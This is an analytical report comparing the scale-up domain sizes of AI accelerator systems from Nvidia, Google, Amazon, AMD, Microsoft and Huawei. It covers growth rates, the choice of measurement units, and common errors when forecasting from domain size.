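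Sources disagree about when Helios reaches volume production. AMD (2025) promised the rack for the third quarter of 2026. The Next Web's *AMD's Helios puts 72 GPUs and 31 terabytes of HBM4* (2026) forecast only engineering samples in 2026 and mass production in the second quarter of 2027. But in November 2026 AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that the first racks were already running at Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, according to 杨 (2026) in *AMD苏姿丰：预计Helios机柜的交付将在四季度放量*. Hsiao (2026), in *AMD expands server CPU ambitions*, also reports the first revenue. AMD seems to have delivered the first racks on time, but it did not expect deployments to rise substantially until the fourth quarter.

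The successor, Helios 500, is due in 2027, but AMD has not published its domain size. Tom's Hardware's *AMD preps Mega Pod with 256 Instinct MI500 GPUs* cites a SemiAnalysis report of 256 GPU packages and cautions that such early plans can change.

### Microsoft's Maia 200

Microsoft introduced the Maia 200, an inference chip for its own data centers, in January 2026. Each chip has 216 GB of HBM and can send 1.4 TB/s to other chips. Direct links connect the four chips on a tray, and Ethernet switches connect the trays into clusters of up to 6,144 chips. Microsoft calls both levels a scale-up network.

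Counted as 6,144 chips, Maia's domain is the largest outside Google except for Huawei's 8,192-chip Atlas 950, which nobody is known to run at full size. But 6,144 is best read as the most chips the network can connect, and it would be a mistake to use it in a forecast. By Nesov's formula, it would mean Microsoft could already serve a model of 1,300 trillion parameters, nearly the size he expects in 2031. The formula assumes that all the chips can exchange tokens at full speed, and Microsoft's announcement does not give the bandwidth between distant trays.

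### The systems in one table

All speeds in the table are for dense 8-bit arithmetic, so they exclude the higher speeds that some makers advertise for matrices with many zeros. The figures for the Trainium dies and for the 8-bit speeds of Nvidia's Blackwell racks come from Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator competing directly against Blackwell Ultra*.

| Domain | In volume use | Packages | Compute dies | HBM | Links per package, each way | 8-bit petaflops | Layout | Power |
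|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia DGX H100 | 2023 | 8 | 8 | 0.64 TB | 0.45 TB/s | 16 | switches | about 10 kW |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 2025 | 64 | 128 | 6.1 TB | 0.64 TB/s | 83 | torus | no figure |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | 2025 | 72 | 144 | 13.8 TB | 0.9 TB/s | 360 | switches | about 120 kW |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 | 2025 | 72 | 144 | 20.7 TB | 0.9 TB/s | 360 | switches | up to about 150 kW |
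| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 2025 | 384 | 768 | 49 TB | 0.35 TB/s | 580 | two layers of switches | about 560 kW |
| Google Ironwood | 2025 | 9,216 | 18,432 | 1,770 TB | 0.6 TB/s | 42,500 | torus | nearly 10 MW |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2026 | 144 | 288 | 20.7 TB | about 1 TB/s | 362 | two layers of switches | no figure |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | 2026 | up to 6,144 | no figure | 1,330 TB | 1.4 TB/s | 31,000 | direct links, then switches | 4.6 MW, chips only |
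| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | late 2026 | 72 | 144 | 20.7 TB | 1.8 TB/s | about 1,260 | switches | about 180–216 kW |
| AMD Helios | late 2026 | 72 | no figure | 31 TB | 1.8 TB/s | 1,400 | switches | no figure |
| Google TPU 8i | not yet for rent | 1,152 | no figure | 332 TB | 1.2 TB/s | no figure | Boardfly | no figure |
| Google TPU 8t | not yet for rent | 9,600 | no figure | 2,070 TB | 1.2 TB/s | about 60,000 | torus | no figure |

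The power column is the least comparable because Nvidia's figures are for a rack, Google's is for a whole pod, and Maia's is the chip's 750-watt limit multiplied by 6,144 chips. The Trainium link figures are based on the assumption that AWS counts bandwidth in both directions.

### Growth rates and what they hide

Growth since the first Nvidia and Google domains depends heavily on the unit:

| Measure | Nvidia, DGX-1 (2016) to GB200 NVL72 (2025) | Google, TPU v2 (2017) to Ironwood (2025) |
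|---|---|---|
| Packages | 9x, or 28% a year | 36x, or 57% a year |
| Compute dies | 18x, or 38% a year | 72x, or 71% a year |
| HBM | 108x, or 68% a year | about 430x, or 114% a year |
| 16-bit arithmetic | about 1,060x, or 117% a year | about 1,770x, or 155% a year |

Memory per package grew twelvefold at both companies, from 16 to 192 GB. The rest of the growth in the HBM row comes from the increase in the number of packages.

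Nvidia's growth rate of 28% a year is an average that matches no single year. Its largest domain in ordinary use had eight GPUs in 2016, 16 in 2018, eight again from 2020, and 72 once the GB200 racks arrived. The measured rate therefore depends on the starting year. The count tripled each year on average from 2023 to 2025, but it has not grown since, and it will stay flat for three years if Kyber does slip to 2028.

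The number of chips in Google's largest pods rose 37-fold from TPU v2 to TPU 8t, but nearly all of the growth came before 2024. The number grew by 81% a year up to TPU v5p. Since then it has grown by 7% in total, or about 2% a year, while HBM per pod has grown by 34% a year. Computing power per pod grew faster still. An Ironwood pod does about five times as much 16-bit arithmetic as a v5p pod from two years earlier, with 3% more chips.

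Memory and arithmetic per package improve with nearly every generation of chips, but the number of packages grows only when engineers change the network, for example by moving from a circuit board to a rack of copper cables, or from a flat grid to cubes of chips connected by optical switches with mirrors. The reach of copper and the number of switch ports then set the new size, sometimes for years. Demand can also limit the size. Google's customers seldom ran jobs that filled a pod, so most of them would have had little use for a pod of 20,000 chips.

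### The choice of measure

Amazon's larger Trainium3 domain has twice as many chips as Nvidia's GB300 rack, but whether that makes it the bigger system depends on the unit used to measure size.

| Measure | Trainium3 | GB300 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages | 144 | 72 | 2.0 |
| Compute dies | 288 | 144 | 2.0 |
| HBM | 20.7 TB | 20.7 TB | 1.0 |
| HBM bandwidth | 706 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 1.2 |
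| 8-bit petaflops | 362 | 360 | 1.0 |
| 4-bit petaflops | 362 | 1,080 | 0.34 |

HBM capacity is the right measure of whether a model fits, and the two systems have the same amount. Decode speed also depends on HBM bandwidth. Neither measure works for systems that decode from on-chip memory. AWS now pairs Trainium3 with such a chip in a system called Trainium3SR. Dotson (2026), in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*, reports that the system raised the peak speed of Amazon's Ergo model from 400 to 2,200 tokens per second, which could not be predicted from HBM figures.

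Operations per second matter most for the cost and length of a training run, but they should be totaled over the whole cluster because data parallelism works across domains. Customers buy and replace packages, so counting packages suits questions about price and failures. Dies matter to programmers when software treats each one as a separate device, as it does on Ironwood. They are a poor unit for measuring trends because their size varies. Huawei, for example, cut the area of its dies by 40% from one generation to the next.

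For expert exchange during decode, a better measure is how many chips can reach one another within a given delay. In a large three-dimensional torus, the number of chips within h hops, including the starting chip, is

(4h³ + 6h² + 8h + 3) ÷ 3

as long as the hops don't reach all the way around a ring. Three hops give 63 chips, whether the pod has 4,096 or 9,216. At about a microsecond per hop, that takes three microseconds. DeepSeek's engineers measured 3.3 microseconds for a small message over NVLink inside a server. If delays in a 72-GPU rack are similar, then by this measure a Google pod and an Nvidia rack are about the same size. The Boardfly layout does much better over longer distances. Seven hops reach all 1,152 chips of a TPU 8i pod, but only 575 in a torus.

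This measure is also the hardest to apply, because companies measure delay differently. Amazon's figure of just under 10 microseconds between Trainium3 chips probably includes time spent in software, which per-hop figures exclude. A fair comparison would require timing the same exchange on every system, at several message sizes.

### Mistakes in forecasting from domain size

Forecasters can easily mistake an announced system for a deployed one. Nvidia announced a 256-GPU domain for the H100 in 2022, but nobody is known to have used it in production. A series built from announcements would show Nvidia's domains growing 32-fold in 2022, then shrinking by almost three quarters when the GB200 rack appeared. In practice, they grew ninefold. Specifications also change before launch. In 2025, Converge Digest's *AMD Lays Out Full Stack Vision for AI Infrastructure* listed 19.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth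 for AMD's next GPU, but the finished MI455X has 23.3 TB/s.

The choice of number format can double the measured gain from one chip to the next. When Amazon first described Trainium4 in December 2025, it promised six times Trainium3's performance at 4 bits and three times at 8 bits, according to Converge Digest's *AWS Launches Trainium3 UltraServers to Scale Frontier AI* (2025). The 4-bit gain is twice as large because Trainium4 would run twice as fast at 4 bits as at 8, while Trainium3 runs no faster. Amazon has since raised the target to ten times. That figure probably also refers to 4 bits, so a forecaster who adds it to a series of 8-bit results may overstate the chip's performance by a factor of two.

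Treating a torus like a switched network can hide progress as well as exaggerate it. Amazon's Trainium2 domain and the smaller version of its Trainium3 domain both have 64 chips, so a chart of chip counts shows no change. But in an all-to-all exchange, the links between servers limit each Trainium2 chip to sending about 128 GB/s, by the formula for a torus. Each Trainium3 chip should be able to send about 1,000 GB/s if the switches can carry the full traffic. For a mixture-of-experts model, that eightfold increase could matter more than doubling the number of chips.

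A single jump is a poor basis for extrapolating a trend. Nvidia's domains grew from eight GPUs in 2023 to 72 in 2025, a factor of three per year. At that rate, they would reach 1,944 GPUs in 2028, but Nvidia plans racks of 144 for that year, if SemiAnalysis is right about the delay. The jump came from expanding the domain from a server to a rack with copper links, which Nvidia could do only once. The next jump depends on cheap and reliable optics, and the date of the last one is of little help in predicting when those will arrive.

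### What the existing data record

No public data set tracks domain size consistently over time. Epoch AI's database of machine-learning hardware lists each chip's memory, link bandwidth and arithmetic speed in several number formats. It is a good source on the growth of link bandwidth, but it describes chips one at a time, so it doesn't record how many chips the links can join, in what layout or with what delay. Epoch AI's data on clusters and data centers give the number and type of chips, their power and their total capacity in H100-equivalents. That unit doesn't reflect domain size, because a B200 counts for about the same in an eight-GPU server as in a 72-GPU rack.

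Epoch AI's sales estimates come closest to a record of domains in use. The estimated 48,000 GB200 and GB300 racks contain about 3.5 million GPUs and 800,000 TB of HBM. With similar counts for eight-GPU servers and TPU slices, a forecaster could calculate what share of the world's accelerators is in domains of each size. That would be more useful than a record of the largest domain on sale, but the only data Google has published on the sizes of the slices its users ran covers a single day in 2022.

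*AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (2025) mentions SemiAnalysis's own models of accelerators and data centers. SemiAnalysis sells these models to clients, so outsiders see only the results it publishes. Nesov's table is public and goes further than the others by using HBM per domain to calculate a limit on model size, but it is a forecast that relies on planned hardware for the later years.

Comparisons in the trade press cover more systems but contain more errors. The table in Tom's Hardware separates packages from dies, which few others do. However, it lists 48 packages for Trainium2's domain instead of the 64 in AWS's documentation, and one figure in a row of dense figures is sparse, making it almost four times too high. Sparse and dense figures are easy to confuse in AWS's own specifications, because the 83.2 petaflops AWS advertises for a 16-chip server with sparse arithmetic is exactly the figure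 for the 64-chip domain with dense arithmetic.

### Whether domain size adds to total compute

Once a forecaster knows how much computing power a lab has, knowing the size of its domains adds little to predictions of how capable its models will be. Google had domains of 4,096 chips in 2020, when Nvidia's had eight GPUs. Yet OpenAI, which relied on Nvidia's GPUs, released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it was clearly better than Google's PaLM. One case proves little, and the labs differed in much besides hardware, but if domain size were a strong predictor, a 500-fold advantage should have put Google's models far ahead in the following years. Huawei's customers are in a similar position today, with larger domains than any of Nvidia's but far less total computing power.

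The number of chips in a domain also doesn't predict the cost of running a model. Chen, Shan and Gao (2026), in *AWS Challenger*, report that Trainium3 and Google's TPUs now match or beat Nvidia's GB300 on cost per token in SemiAnalysis' InferenceX benchmark. Trainium3 domains have up to 144 chips and TPU domains up to 9,216, compared with 72 for the GB300. Chip prices and software quality probably explain more of the result than domain size does.

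Domain size has changed too rarely for statistics to settle the question. Nvidia's has changed three times in ten years, and the last change coincided with a new chip, a new number format and a surge in spending. The best evidence comes from tests that hold the chip constant, such as SemiAnalysis' comparison of Blackwell GPUs in servers and in racks. In that comparison, the rack's advantage depended on how fast each user received tokens.

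Domain size is therefore most useful as a correction to the part of a lab's computing power that it uses for fast decode. Suppose a lab uses half its GPU time to generate tokens at 100 per second per user, and moves from eight-GPU servers to racks with the same GPUs. In SemiAnalysis' test, the rack produced 2.23 times as many tokens per GPU at that speed, so this half of the work would take 1 ÷ 2.23 as long, and total GPU time would fall to 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 2.23 = 0.72 of its previous level. That is equivalent to having 38% more GPUs, but the lab gets this gain only once. AWS estimates that the computing power used for pretraining has grown more than fourfold a year, according to 智东西, and at that rate 38% is less than three months' growth.
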